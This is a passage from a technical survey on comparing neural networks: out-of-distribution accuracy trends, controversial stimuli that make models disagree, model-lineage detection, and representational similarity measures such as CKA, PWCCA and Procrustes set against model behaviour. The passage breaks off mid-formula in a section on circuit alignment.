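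The relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can depend on a model's training data. For the wildlife photographs, Miller and colleagues found one trend for networks pretrained on ImageNet and another for networks trained from scratch. In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) compared more than 200 ImageNet classifiers. Only three highly accurate ones kept at least 90% of their accuracy under natural shifts such as sketches, and all three were trained on huge collections of images paired with text. A large CLIP model and a ResNet-34 had similar in-distribution accuracies, 75.5% and 73.3%, but CLIP kept 94% of its accuracy under these shifts and the ResNet only 42%. A plot without CLIP-like models would not show this difference. Part of the difference may come from exposure to similar images during training, though, since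 web images include many drawings.

Miller and colleagues point out that even a perfect line has exceptions, such as a model that answers normally on some inputs and guesses on the rest. On the invented shift above, an ordinary ten-class model on the line might be 95% accurate in distribution and 75% accurate outside it. If it guessed on a random half of all inputs, its accuracy would be about 53% in distribution and 43% outside it, but the line would predict only 23% outside it for a model with that in-distribution accuracy. Nobody would use this model in practice, but it shows that the line describes the models people usually train and does not follow from the two distributions alone.

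### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

The line predicts that models with equal ordinary accuracy will have equal shifted accuracy, so any real difference between them is a deviation from the line. The size of these deviations depends on the shift, so the wide spread of the hundred BERT models on HANS need not conflict with the line.

On ImageNetV2, the deviations from the line are tiny. Jordan found real differences there between ResNet-18 reruns, but they would be invisible on a plot of models with accuracies tens of points apart, so the same test set can show both an almost perfect line and real differences between seeds. The deviations were larger for the ResNet-50 runs of D'Amour and colleagues on pixelated images, and larger still on HANS. HANS makes a shortcut harmful, and the line tends to fail on shifts of that kind.

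Models can also fall on the line and still disagree on individual inputs. The same ResNet-50 runs had nearly the same accuracy as each other on both ImageNet and ObjectNet, but two of them typically disagreed on about half of the ObjectNet images.

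## Inputs constructed to make models disagree

A researcher can search directly for inputs on which two models disagree, rather than collecting shifted inputs and checking whether the models happen to disagree on them. Ordinary test sets may contain very few such inputs. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 10,000 test images. Two of the networks that Golan and colleagues compared misclassify 0.24% and 0.47% of these images, so they can disagree on at most 71.

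### Climbing from noise to a disputed image

To synthesise controversial stimuli for models A and B, Golan and colleagues maximise a score. If A is to see category $a$ and B category $b$, the score is

$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(a\mid x),\;1-p_A(b\mid x),\;p_B(b\mid x),\;1-p_B(a\mid x)\,\},$$

where $p_A(a\mid x)$ is the probability, according to model A, that image $x$ contains category $a$. Since the score is the smallest of the four numbers, it is high only if A sees $a$ and not $b$ while B sees $b$ and not $a$. Most classifiers must divide a total probability of 1 among the categories. Golan et al. replaced this last step with a separate probability for each category, because a person may see two digits in an image or none.

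The program starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until this score stops rising. To do this, it maximizes a smooth approximation of the minimum, which it brings closer to the true minimum in three stages. If the final score is below 0.85, it restarts from new noise, up to five times. Golan and colleagues kept images with a score of at least 0.75. The search can fail, and it must fail if both models assign exactly the same images to each of the two categories.

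With ten digits there are 90 ways to choose the two targets, so each pair of models yields up to 90 images. Golan et al. picked 20 per pair, maximising the total score while making each digit a target exactly twice for each model. They recommend starting from noise because any recognisable feature in the result must then come from the models. An image that started as a real 8 may still look like an 8 only because of its starting point.

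Thirty participants then rated 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary MNIST images, judging how probable it was that each digit was present on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. For CIFAR-10, two groups of 30 participants each rated 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones. The second group saw a new batch of controversial images. A model's match with people is the correlation between its probabilities and each participant's ratings across all images and categories, averaged over participants.

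### Which models matched people

The nine MNIST models and seven CIFAR-10 models included discriminative networks, which learn only to map images to labels, and generative models, which learn what images of each category look like. The simplest generative model, a Gaussian kernel density estimator (KDE), compares an image's pixels with those of the training images in each category. ABS ("analysis by synthesis") has a separate image-generating network for each digit and chooses the digit whose network best accounts for the image. ABS reportedly does not scale to CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 experiment used JEM, a hybrid trained both to classify images and to model their distribution. The table gives results for ten of the sixteen models.

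| Model | Test error | Match with people, ordinary images | Match with people, controversial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: small VGG (discriminative) | 0.47% | 0.919 | 0.434 |
| MNIST: Capsule Network (discriminative) | 0.24% | 0.921 | 0.439 |
| MNIST: adversarially trained ($\ell_2$) | 1.07% | 0.887 | 0.565 |
| MNIST: Gaussian KDE (generative) | 3.21% | 0.675 | 0.621 |
| MNIST: ABS (generative) | 1.00% | 0.779 | 0.671 |
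| CIFAR-10: VGG-16, pretrained on ImageNet | 4.37% | 0.894 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide-ResNet (discriminative) | 6.22% | 0.795 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-10: adversarially trained ($\ell_\infty$) | 12.97% | 0.696 | 0.340 |
| CIFAR-10: Gaussian KDE (generative) | 61.21% | 0.133 | 0.080 |
| CIFAR-10: JEM (hybrid) | 9.71% | 0.827 | 0.351 |

Across all the images, ABS matched people's ratings best on digits, and JEM matched them best on CIFAR-10. On the controversial CIFAR-10 images alone, JEM was not significantly better than the adversarially trained networks. No model predicted a participant's ratings as well as the average of the other participants' ratings did.

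The models ranked very differently on the two kinds of image. The rank correlation between the two match scores is −0.77 across the nine MNIST models and 0.29 across the seven CIFAR-10 models. Part of the MNIST figure is noise, since five of the nine models scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on ordinary digits, but ABS and the KDE were clearly the worst on ordinary digits and the best on controversial ones. These inputs therefore do more than magnify differences already visible on the ordinary test set, unlike the mild shifts on which models keep their order.

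JEM and the Wide-ResNet make the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture. JEM adds a generative training objective and refines its internal representation of each image before classifying it. The two models match people about equally well on ordinary images, but JEM's correlation with human judgments is more than twice as high on the controversial ones.

When both models in a pair were ordinary discriminative networks, the images usually looked meaningless to people, which is evidence against both models. This was true even of a VGG trained on many non-digit images as examples of "no digit". But when one of the MNIST models was discriminative and the other was generative, the image was almost always a recognisable digit, and it matched the generative model's classification. ABS kept its advantage when the search started from real digits. Having one network per digit doesn't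 explain the advantage, since ten VGGs, one for each digit, were no closer to people's judgments than a single VGG.

People's ratings of such strange images depend partly on the instructions. In pilot runs with CIFAR-10, some participants rated every unnatural image zero in all ten categories. Golan et al. then told participants that every image contained hints of at least one category, and asked them to give a rating of at least 25% to any category an image reminded them of.

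### Adversarial examples and copied models

An adversarial example, an image altered slightly to fool one model, may fool another in the same way. If both models take an altered 7 for a 3, the image reveals a weakness but doesn't tell them apart. A controversial stimulus is constructed to make two models disagree, so it always tells those two apart. Comparing models this way can't reveal errors that both share, so a model that wins every comparison may still have serious faults.

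The similarity of two models can be measured by how often adversarial examples made for one also fool the other. Klabunde and colleagues describe a version by Hwang and colleagues. It takes the images that both models classify correctly, makes an adversarial example from each image for each model, and tests it on the other model. If a share $T$ of these examples also fools the other model, the similarity is $\log(\max\{\varepsilon,\,100\,T\})$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

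*ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses adversarial examples to detect whether one model is derived from another. A model's owner may want to know this to enforce a licence, and users may want to know whether an app has inherited a flaw from a public model. Ordinary images are of little use for this because competent classifiers respond to them similarly, even when the classifiers are unrelated.

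The method starts with 100 ordinary images $x_i$ and finds a slightly altered version $x_i'$ of each. It chooses the alterations to move the outputs of the first model, $f$, far from the original outputs and far from one another. It then records how strongly $f$ reacts to each alteration:

$$v_f=\big(\mathrm{dist}(f(x_1),f(x_1')),\,\dots,\,\mathrm{dist}(f(x_{100}),f(x_{100}'))\big).$$

The second model, $g$, receives the same 200 images, and the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between $v_f$ and $v_g$. Every distance is between two outputs of the same model, so the method can compare an animal classifier with a flower classifier even though they share no categories. Klabunde and colleagues point out that the method is not symmetric, because the alterations target only one of the models.

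Li and colleagues tested the method on 144 pairs in which one model was derived from the other, for instance by fine-tuning it, removing some of its weights or training a smaller model to imitate it. They counted a pair as correctly identified if it scored higher than all 71 reference pairs, in which an unrelated model replaced one of the two. The method correctly identified 132 pairs, or 91.7%. It missed all 12 pairs containing "stolen" models, which were trained on the original's outputs but had a different architecture. A simpler method, which checks whether the two models give the same labels to adversarial images, also missed all 12.

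This failure is a problem for an owner looking for thieves, but it is informative about the models. A thief trains the copy to match the original's answers on a set of queried images, which does not force the copy to share the original's weak points. The method seems to detect inherited features more than similar answers, so two models could agree closely on ordinary images and still get a low score.

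### Faces, sentences and instructions

Researchers have also constructed inputs for judgements that have no correct label. In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022), 90 participants judged how different the two faces in each pair looked. Six networks with the same VGG-16 architecture but different training were compared on how well they predicted these judgements, using the distance between a network's activations for the two faces as its prediction. All six did about equally well on both randomly sampled and systematically varied faces, so neither set could separate them.

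The researchers then optimised the face pairs by treating each candidate network in turn as the true model of human judgement and searching for faces that would distinguish it from the others. These pairs did separate the networks, and the best model of human judgement was the network that had learned to recover the settings of a 3D face model from a rendered image. That network had an advantage, though, because a 3D face model also generated the test faces. The result is therefore better evidence that optimised pairs can separate the networks than that people perceive faces by reversing a rendering process.

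Text is harder to optimise because one cannot change a word by a tiny amount. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked 100 people which of two eight-word sentences they would be more likely to encounter. They compared nine language models, from tables of two-word frequencies to GPT-2, by checking whether each gave the higher probability to the sentence that people chose. On random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the nine models did not differ significantly.

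The next test used pairs of Reddit sentences that two models ranked in opposite orders. For example, GPT-2 gave a higher probability to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" than to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". ELECTRA ranked them the other way, and all ten participants who saw the pair preferred the sentence about rust. On these pairs, many differences between models became significant, with GPT-2 and RoBERTa closest to people. Replacing words one at a time to create new sentences separated the models further. Starting from "Luke has a ton of experience with winning", the search produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which is at least as probable as the original under ELECTRA but much less probable under GPT-2.

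The synthetic sentences also exposed faults in the best models. For all nine models, when people had to choose between an original sentence and an altered one that the model rated at least as probable, they tended to prefer the original. But the models differed in training text as well as architecture, so the experiment does not show why some matched people's judgments more closely than others.

*Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) compares instruction-following models by generating a large pool of instructions from a few seeds and selecting those on which two models' responses differ most. People then judge which response is better. A diversity requirement keeps the selected instructions from all testing the same weakness. The approach comes from a 2008 method for comparing measures of image quality. With open-ended responses,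 disagreement no longer guarantees that one model is wrong, because people may rate two very different answers equally highly.

### Do constructed inputs exaggerate differences?

They do, and for a choice between two options one can calculate by how much. Suppose that models A and B agree with people on shares $a_A$ and $a_B$ of ordinary inputs, and disagree with each other on a share $D$. If we keep only the inputs on which they disagree, the gap between them becomes

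$$\frac{a_A-a_B}{D}.$$

With $a_A=99\%$, $a_B=98\%$ and $D=2\%$, A is right on 75% of the disputed inputs and B on 25%, so a gap of one percentage point becomes a gap of 50. Testing on disputed inputs therefore requires fewer human judgements, which are expensive. The gap would become statistically significant with about 16 disputed inputs, compared with about 800 random ones. However, the larger gap doesn't show how often the models will differ in ordinary use unless the researcher also reports $D$.

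A model's score on such inputs also depends on which models it is paired with. In the sentence experiment, exactly one of the two targeted models matches each human choice, so their accuracies on those pairs must add up to 100%. GPT-2 would score lower if it were paired with stronger models. The image experiments reduce this problem by testing every model on every image. Each MNIST model was a target for only 160 of the 720 controversial images. Still, a tenth model would add 180 images and could change all the scores.

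A successful search also does not prove that two models are very different. Golan and colleagues found controversial images for a single VGG and the set of ten VGGs, and for simple classifiers that read different layers of the same network. They used only one trained network per model and acknowledge that the quirks of a single run could lower a model's score. Attributing a difference to the training recipe would again require a baseline from reruns, with images constructed for each pair of runs.

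*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* compares optimised stimuli to a magnifying glass, in answer to the charge that they exaggerate differences between models. It treats performance on them as a test statistic for deciding between candidate models, not as an absolute score. This is a good reply as long as the search only enlarges a difference that also exists on ordinary inputs. It is less convincing when the ranking reverses, as it did for digits. ABS matches people better on controversial images, while the small VGG matches them better on ordinary ones, so the better model depends on which inputs matter, and for reading ordinary handwriting it is the VGG.

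The models' answers may well be arbitrary on the synthesised images that look meaningless to people. But arbitrary answers would not have produced recognisable digits time after time, so they cannot easily explain why people sided so consistently with the generative models on digits. The first stage of the sentence experiment avoids this problem because its disputed pairs, taken from Reddit, consisted of sentences that people had written. Those pairs separated models that random pairs from the same source could not.

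## Whether representational similarity predicts out-of-distribution differences

Comparing two models' activations on ordinary inputs would be simpler than testing the models on shifted inputs, if the comparison could predict whether they will behave differently there. Shifted inputs can be hard to collect or construct, and a researcher who does not know what the models have learned may choose the wrong ones. Several standard similarity measures predict the BERT models' differences on HANS moderately well, but on the other shifted test sets researchers have tried, the same measures did little better than chance.

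### Three measures

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the tables of activations that two networks produce at some layer for the same $N$ inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. Researchers usually begin by subtracting each column's mean. The units of one network have no natural counterparts in the other, and similarity measures differ in how they handle this.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks, avoids matching units altogether. The product $XX^{\mathsf T}$ is a table of $N$ rows and $N$ columns that records how similar each pair of inputs is according to the first network, and $YY^{\mathsf T}$ does the same for the second. CKA treats each of these tables as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

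$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^{\mathsf T},YY^{\mathsf T}\rangle}{\|XX^{\mathsf T}\|_F\,\|YY^{\mathsf T}\|_F}=\frac{\|X^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F}.$$

Here $\|M\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ serves as a distance.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds a second such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on, which gives a series of correlations $\rho_1,\rho_2,\dots$ A plain average of these counts faint patterns of activity as much as dominant ones. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) therefore uses a weighted average,

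$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle|,$$

where $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum from the first network and $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$. The weights come only from $X$, so swapping the two networks can change the score. The distance is again 1 minus the score.

Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating or reflecting one table to bring it as close as possible to the other:

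$$d^2(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\|XQ-Y\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^{\mathsf T}Y\|_*.$$

The matrix $Q$ ranges over rotations and reflections, and $\|M\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $M$. The singular values of a table of activations measure how strongly it varies along each independent direction. Scaling both tables to size 1 first keeps $d^2$ between 0 and 2.

### What each measure overlooks

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) compares the similarity measures on a simplified case where two representations vary along the same directions but by different amounts. For example, the singular values might be 10 and 3 in one network and 10 and 1 in the other.

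| Measure | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | $1-\dfrac{10^2\cdot10^2+3^2\cdot1^2}{\sqrt{10^4+3^4}\,\sqrt{10^4+1^4}}$ | 0.003 |
| Procrustes (squared, after scaling) | $2-\dfrac{2\,(10\cdot10+3\cdot1)}{\sqrt{109}\,\sqrt{101}}$ | 0.037 |
| PWCCA | Both correlations are 1 | 0 |

PWCCA gives 0 because shrinking a variable does not change its correlations. One argument for ignoring size is that the next layer can undo any invertible linear transformation by adjusting its weights. Kornblith and colleagues reply that scale carries information, because gradient descent is sensitive to the scale of each direction and networks trained from different initial weights have similar dominant directions. Another problem is that CCA finds perfect correlations between unrelated networks when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, because some weighted sum of units can then usually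 reproduce any pattern over those inputs.

CKA is almost insensitive to the weaker direction because it squares the singular values of $X^{\mathsf T}Y$, which are 100 and 3 in the example. The weaker direction makes up 2.9% of the sum that Procrustes uses, but only 0.09% of the sum of squares that CKA uses. If the second network lost this direction completely, the CKA distance would rise only to 0.004, while the squared Procrustes distance would rise to 0.084. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) attributes the dominance of high-variance components in CKA to the same squaring and confirms the effect on five sets of brain recordings.

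Procrustes distance also depends on size, though less steeply. If one network has singular values of 10 and 0.3 and the other has 10 and 0.1, the squared distance is only 0.0004, although the weaker direction has again shrunk to a third of its size. None of the three formulas accounts for whether later layers use a direction to decide the answer.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) interprets similarity measures in terms of linear readouts, which are simple classifiers or predictors trained on a layer's activations. CKA and CCA measure how well the best readouts from two networks agree on average over a range of tasks. The Procrustes distance puts an upper limit on how far apart the readouts can be. A stress test may depend on a single readout, such as one that distinguishes subject from object, and average agreement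 over many tasks can be a poor predictor of agreement on that readout.

All three measures also depend on the inputs. In the earlier example, 99% of circles are red and 99% of squares are blue. Suppose one network has a single unit that outputs +1 for red and −1 for blue, and another has a single unit that outputs +1 for circles and −1 for squares. If the two shapes are equally common, the units' activations correlate at 0.98 on ordinary pictures. The PWCCA distance is 0.02 and the other two are 0.04, although the networks would disagree on half of the pictures if the colours were random. If colour and shape always matched, every distance would be exactly 0. Comparing networks on ordinary inputs can therefore predict their behaviour elsewhere only if the activations contain further information about the rule each network learned. This is plausible, but not guaranteed, in a layer with hundreds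 of units.

### Testing a measure against behaviour

A good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore others. Ding and colleagues began with two informal tests on BERT models from different pretraining runs. In the first, the PWCCA distance between layer 7 of two models was larger than the distance between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model, which suggests that PWCCA is too sensitive to the random seed. Under CKA, the two models' seventh layers were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance fell between the two, since layers of the same model had to be four or five layers apart to differ more than the two seventh layers did.

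For the second test, they deleted the weakest directions from the last layer one at a time until, by a given measure, the damaged layer was further from the original than the same layer in a model trained from a second seed would be. They also trained a linear classifier to recognise a sentence's sentiment from the remaining directions. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and chance was 50%.

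| Measure | Directions deleted before the measure registers the damage | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

These tests rest on the intuition that reruns are essentially the same model, which the results on HANS contradict. Ding and colleagues therefore replaced them with a procedure that uses measured behaviour as the standard. Applied to shifted inputs, it has four steps:

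1. Take the model with the highest accuracy on the shifted inputs as the reference.
2. Run ordinary, in-distribution inputs through every model, and compute the distance between each model's activations and the reference's at a given layer.
3. Compute the gap between each model's accuracy on the shifted inputs and the reference's.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the distances and the gaps.

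The activations come only from in-distribution inputs, and the accuracies only from out-of-distribution inputs. A high correlation means that models whose activations differ more from the reference model's on in-distribution inputs also tend to fall further behind it in accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs.

Suppose there are four models besides the reference:

| Model | Accuracy gap on shifted inputs | Activation distance on ordinary inputs |
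|---|---|---|
| A | 5 points | 0.10 |
| B | 15 points | 0.08 |
| C | 35 points | 0.20 |
| D | 50 points | 0.25 |

Ranked by gap, the models are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and ranked by distance they are 2, 1, 3, 4. Spearman's correlation uses the squared differences in rank:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\,(1^2+1^2+0^2+0^2)}{4\,(4^2-1)}=0.8.$$

Five of the six pairs have the same order in both rankings and one does not, so Kendall's correlation is $\tau=(5-1)/6=0.67$. If there are no ties, $(1+\tau)/2$ is the share of pairs that the distance puts in the right order.

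Ding and colleagues chose the best model as the reference because models can do badly in many different ways. Two poor models may be further from each other than either is from a good one, so distances from a poor model would be harder to interpret.

### Results on shifted inputs

The procedure requires many models that differ on shifted inputs, and Ding and colleagues used three sets of a hundred. The first was McCoy and colleagues' BERT models, whose accuracy they measured on the HANS pairs that contradict the word-overlap rule. For the second, they fine-tuned ten pretraining runs of a smaller version of BERT ten times each on MNLI, then used two stress tests for natural language inference, one involving antonyms and the other numbers. The third was small ResNets trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and tested on 19 corruptions from CIFAR-10-C. The table gives Spearman correlations, averaged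 over layers.

| Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

The paper has no PWCCA result for the ResNets because their layers have more activations than there were images. The 0.041 listed for CKA on CIFAR-10-C in its summary table is the Kendall value for Procrustes distance, and the appendix has the correct CKA figure.

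On HANS, the Kendall correlation for Procrustes distance is 0.398. For two randomly chosen models, the distance therefore predicts which has the larger accuracy gap about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This falls to 59% for antonyms and 52% for both numbers and CIFAR-10-C. The correlation on CIFAR-10-C may be partly an artefact. As written, the procedure also compares the reference model with itself, which gives a distance and a gap of zero. With a hundred models whose distances and gaps were otherwise unrelated, this alone would produce an average Spearman correlation of about 0.03.

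Averaging over layers hides a large difference between them. These are the Spearman correlations for three of the twelve layers of the HANS models:

| Layer | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.361 | 0.405 |
| 7 | 0.647 | 0.658 | 0.647 |
| 12 | 0.465 | 0.192 | 0.574 |

The three measures predict HANS accuracy equally well at layer 7, and CKA comes last overall mainly because of the later layers. From layer 8 onwards, PWCCA does significantly better than Procrustes distance, which does significantly better than CKA. Someone who compared only the last hidden layers, as researchers often do, would conclude that CKA hardly predicts HANS accuracy.

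Ding and colleagues conclude that the measures can detect out-of-distribution differences without access to out-of-distribution data. Computing the distances requires no such data, but the choice of reference model depends on HANS accuracy, so a researcher without shifted inputs would not know which model to measure from. The method is more useful when a researcher already knows that one model behaves well and wants to decide which of its reruns to trust.

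### Why HANS and not the others?

Ding and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak results on the other language tests. Accuracy varied less on those tests than on HANS, so there was less to predict. The models also differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and it may be harder to account for both at once.

The second reason looks stronger, because it also fits the ResNets. The HANS models all started from the same weights, so any distance between them is due to fine-tuning. Of the hundred smaller BERT models, ninety come from a different pretraining run than the reference, and each ResNet started from its own random weights. If models trained separately from scratch end up roughly the same large distance apart, regardless of the rules they learned, that distance will carry little information about accuracy. Repeating the calculation within each group of ten models that share a pretraining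 run would test this, although ten models give only a rough estimate of a correlation.

They add that CKA's dependence on the largest singular values may explain why it doesn't track out-of-distribution errors well. The detailed results only partly support this. CKA did as well as the other measures at layer 7 on HANS and had the highest average of the three on numbers. Procrustes distance and PWCCA, which depend less on the largest singular values, also failed on numbers.

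HANS may also be an unusually favourable case, because a model's distance from the best model may largely indicate which of Juneja and colleagues' two basins it is in. When models instead differ in many small, unrelated ways, a single distance is much less informative.

### Joining the layers of two models

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers at which the two groups of BERT models diverge. They took the ten models with the highest accuracy on the word-overlap part of HANS and the ten with the lowest. They then used model stitching, which feeds the activations from the first $l$ layers of one model, $f$, into the remaining layers of another, $g$:

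$$h(x)=g_{>l}\big(f_{\leq l}(x)\big).$$

If $h$ still performs the task well, the later layers of $g$ can use what the early layers of $f$ produce. Researchers often train a small layer to connect the two parts, because the two networks may order their units differently. Brown and colleagues left this layer out because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights seem to keep their units in the same order.

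Brown and colleagues stitched models together both within and between the two groups and measured accuracy on MNLI. Joining models at an early layer barely lowered accuracy, whichever groups they came from. When more than about three quarters of the layers came from the first model, joining a good model to a bad one lowered accuracy considerably, while joining two good models or two bad ones still had little effect. CKA distinguished the groups in the same late layers. Brown and colleagues infer that all the models build similar general-purpose features at first, and that only the last few layers determine whether a model uses grammar or word overlap.

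This may be compatible with the layer-by-layer results of Ding and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict. They found that CKA predicted HANS accuracy best at layer 7 and worst at layer 12, but they measured this with a rank correlation, which ignores the size of the differences. At layer 7, the distances between models could be tiny but in nearly the right order. At layer 12, the two groups could be clearly apart on average, while individual distances also reflect differences unrelated to HANS.

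Stitching has an advantage over the three distances because it tests whether another network can use the activations, so a direction that carries little variance but matters to the answer would affect the stitched model's accuracy. But Brown and colleagues first sorted the models by HANS accuracy and set aside the eighty in the middle, and they did not try to recover the groups from stitching or CKA alone. The experiment therefore establishes that ordinary inputs contain evidence of the difference, but not that either method could find it without the HANS results.

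### How well do the measures do in distribution?

A larger benchmark suggests that the measures are also unreliable in distribution, so the difficulty of predicting behaviour outside the training distribution may not fully explain why they do badly on shifted inputs. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 similarity measures on language models, image classifiers and networks that process graphs. Two of their six tests compare similarity with behaviour. For these, they trained ten models that differed only in random seed. Across all 45 pairs, they correlated the similarity of the two models' last hidden layers with how much the models differed in accuracy or output probabilities. They measured both similarity and behaviour on ordinary test data.

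The table shows Spearman correlations for two of the models. A positive value means that pairs with less similar activations behaved less alike.

| | BERT, sentiment | ResNet18, ImageNet with 100 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference: Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy difference: CKA | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy difference: PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Difference in probabilities: Procrustes | 0.40 | 0.24 |
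| Difference in probabilities: CKA | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Difference in probabilities: PWCCA | −0.32 | 0.13 |

The average correlations on HANS are higher than any of the correlations with accuracy differences in this table. On an ordinary test set, much of the accuracy difference between reruns is noise, so no measure could predict it well. Differences in the models' probabilities are a better target because they compare them input by input.

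The BERT models in this benchmark came from different pretraining runs. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandaita and Gerken, 2026) lists the benchmark's results for SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model whose ten versions all started from the same pretrained weights. For these versions, the correlation with accuracy differences was 0.48 for CKA and 0.46 for Procrustes distance. This fits the idea that differences between pretraining runs obscure the relationship between representational similarity and accuracy differences, although BERT and SmolLM2 also differ in size and design.

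A third test uses inputs that are shifted for some of the models. Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of models on data with an artificial shortcut that revealed the label always, sometimes or no more often than chance. They then computed representations on a test set where the shortcut was random, and checked whether these were more similar for models from the same group than for models from different groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, CKA and Procrustes distance both scored 1.00 for ResNet18. For BERT they scored 0.38 and 0.43, and the best of the 24 measures scored 0.64.

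No measure did best in every setting. Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image classifiers and eleventh for graph networks. Results also depended on how researchers prepared the activations. Two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in whether they first scale the representations to the same size, but they scored 0.49 and 0.86 at distinguishing BERT models trained with different shares of random labels.

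### Combining several layers

Since the most informative layer varies, Khandaita and Gerken combine several layers before comparing networks. For each layer they compute the table of similarities between inputs, $S=XX^{\mathsf T}$, and convert it into a table of probabilities,

$$P=\frac{1}{N}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}+\alpha HSH.$$

The matrix $H$ subtracts the means, and the factor $\alpha$ is small enough to keep every entry from becoming negative. Each row of $P$ adds up to 1, so $P_{ij}$ can be read as the probability of stepping from input $i$ to input $j$, which is higher if the layer represents them as similar. Multiplying the matrices of several layers gives the probability of getting from $i$ to $j$ by taking one step in each layer in turn. The product strengthens similarities that several layers share and tends to weaken those found in only one. Applying the CKA formula to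 the products for two networks gives AD-CKA (alternating diffusion CKA).

On the tests where the single-layer measures had failed, AD-CKA reached Spearman correlations of 0.41 for antonyms and 0.20 for numbers, with Kendall correlations of 0.29 and 0.14. The published table swaps the labels of the two statistics, as a comparison with Ding and colleagues' original figures shows. AD-CKA orders about 64% of pairs correctly on antonyms and 57% on numbers.

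This improves on the averages for single layers, but the best single layer is a stricter comparison. On numbers, plain CKA reached 0.26 at layer 6, and on antonyms the best single-layer result was 0.35, from PWCCA at the same layer. Those two scores are biased upward because the best of eight layers was picked afterwards. The estimates are also imprecise. Even if the hundred models were independent, the 95% intervals for AD-CKA would run from about 0.2 to 0.6 on antonyms and from about 0 to 0.4 on numbers, and models that share a pretraining run are not independent.

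AD-CKA lets users choose which layers to combine, which the simpler measures don't. On the ReSi benchmark, Khandaita and Gerken used layers from all parts of BERT to predict accuracy differences but only the last two to predict differences in probabilities, and their choices for other models varied too. AD-CKA had the highest correlation with accuracy differences for BERT (0.43) and SmolLM2 (0.58), but for ResNet18 its correlation was 0.17, less than half that of plain CKA. It also cannot combine many layers, because it multiplies their tables together, and the product of many such tables approaches one in which every entry is the same.

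### When activations and behaviour come apart

A better formula may not be enough, because activations and behaviour can differ independently. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that two models of the same kind can assign similar probabilities to the data and still have very different representations. A large distance between two models' representations may therefore have no effect on their answers. Brown and colleagues found a possible example among the Pythia language models. Benchmark performance improves steadily with size, but the middle layers of the 2.8-billion-parameter model have a low CKA with those of every other Pythia model of at least a billion parameters that they compared.

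Models can also make different predictions on inputs where their activations are similar. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) compared the activations of image models trained to resist adversarial changes, both on images where their predictions agreed and on images where they differed. If the activations explained the differences in prediction, they should have been less similar on the second group. Three measures that compare the overall layout of the activations gave higher similarity there, and a fourth, based on each image's nearest neighbours, gave only moderately lower similarity. By elimination, the differences must come from each model's final classifier, which turns activations into predictions and which the measures leave out.

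Klabunde and colleagues conclude in their survey that, in general, if two models' outputs clearly differ, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final classifier accounts for the whole difference. This rule applies to outputs and activations on the same inputs, so it does not imply that models which differ on HANS must have different activations on MNLI. The procedure of Ding and colleagues relies on that further assumption.

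### Comparing circuits

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, argue that activations are the wrong thing to compare. They compare circuits, small networks of units and connections within a model that are responsible for a particular prediction. Their method finds the circuit a model uses for each category in one style of image, such as the circuit for dogs in photographs, and does the same for another style. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the circuit for category $i$ in the first style and the circuit for category $j$ in the second, the circuit alignment score for $c$ categories is

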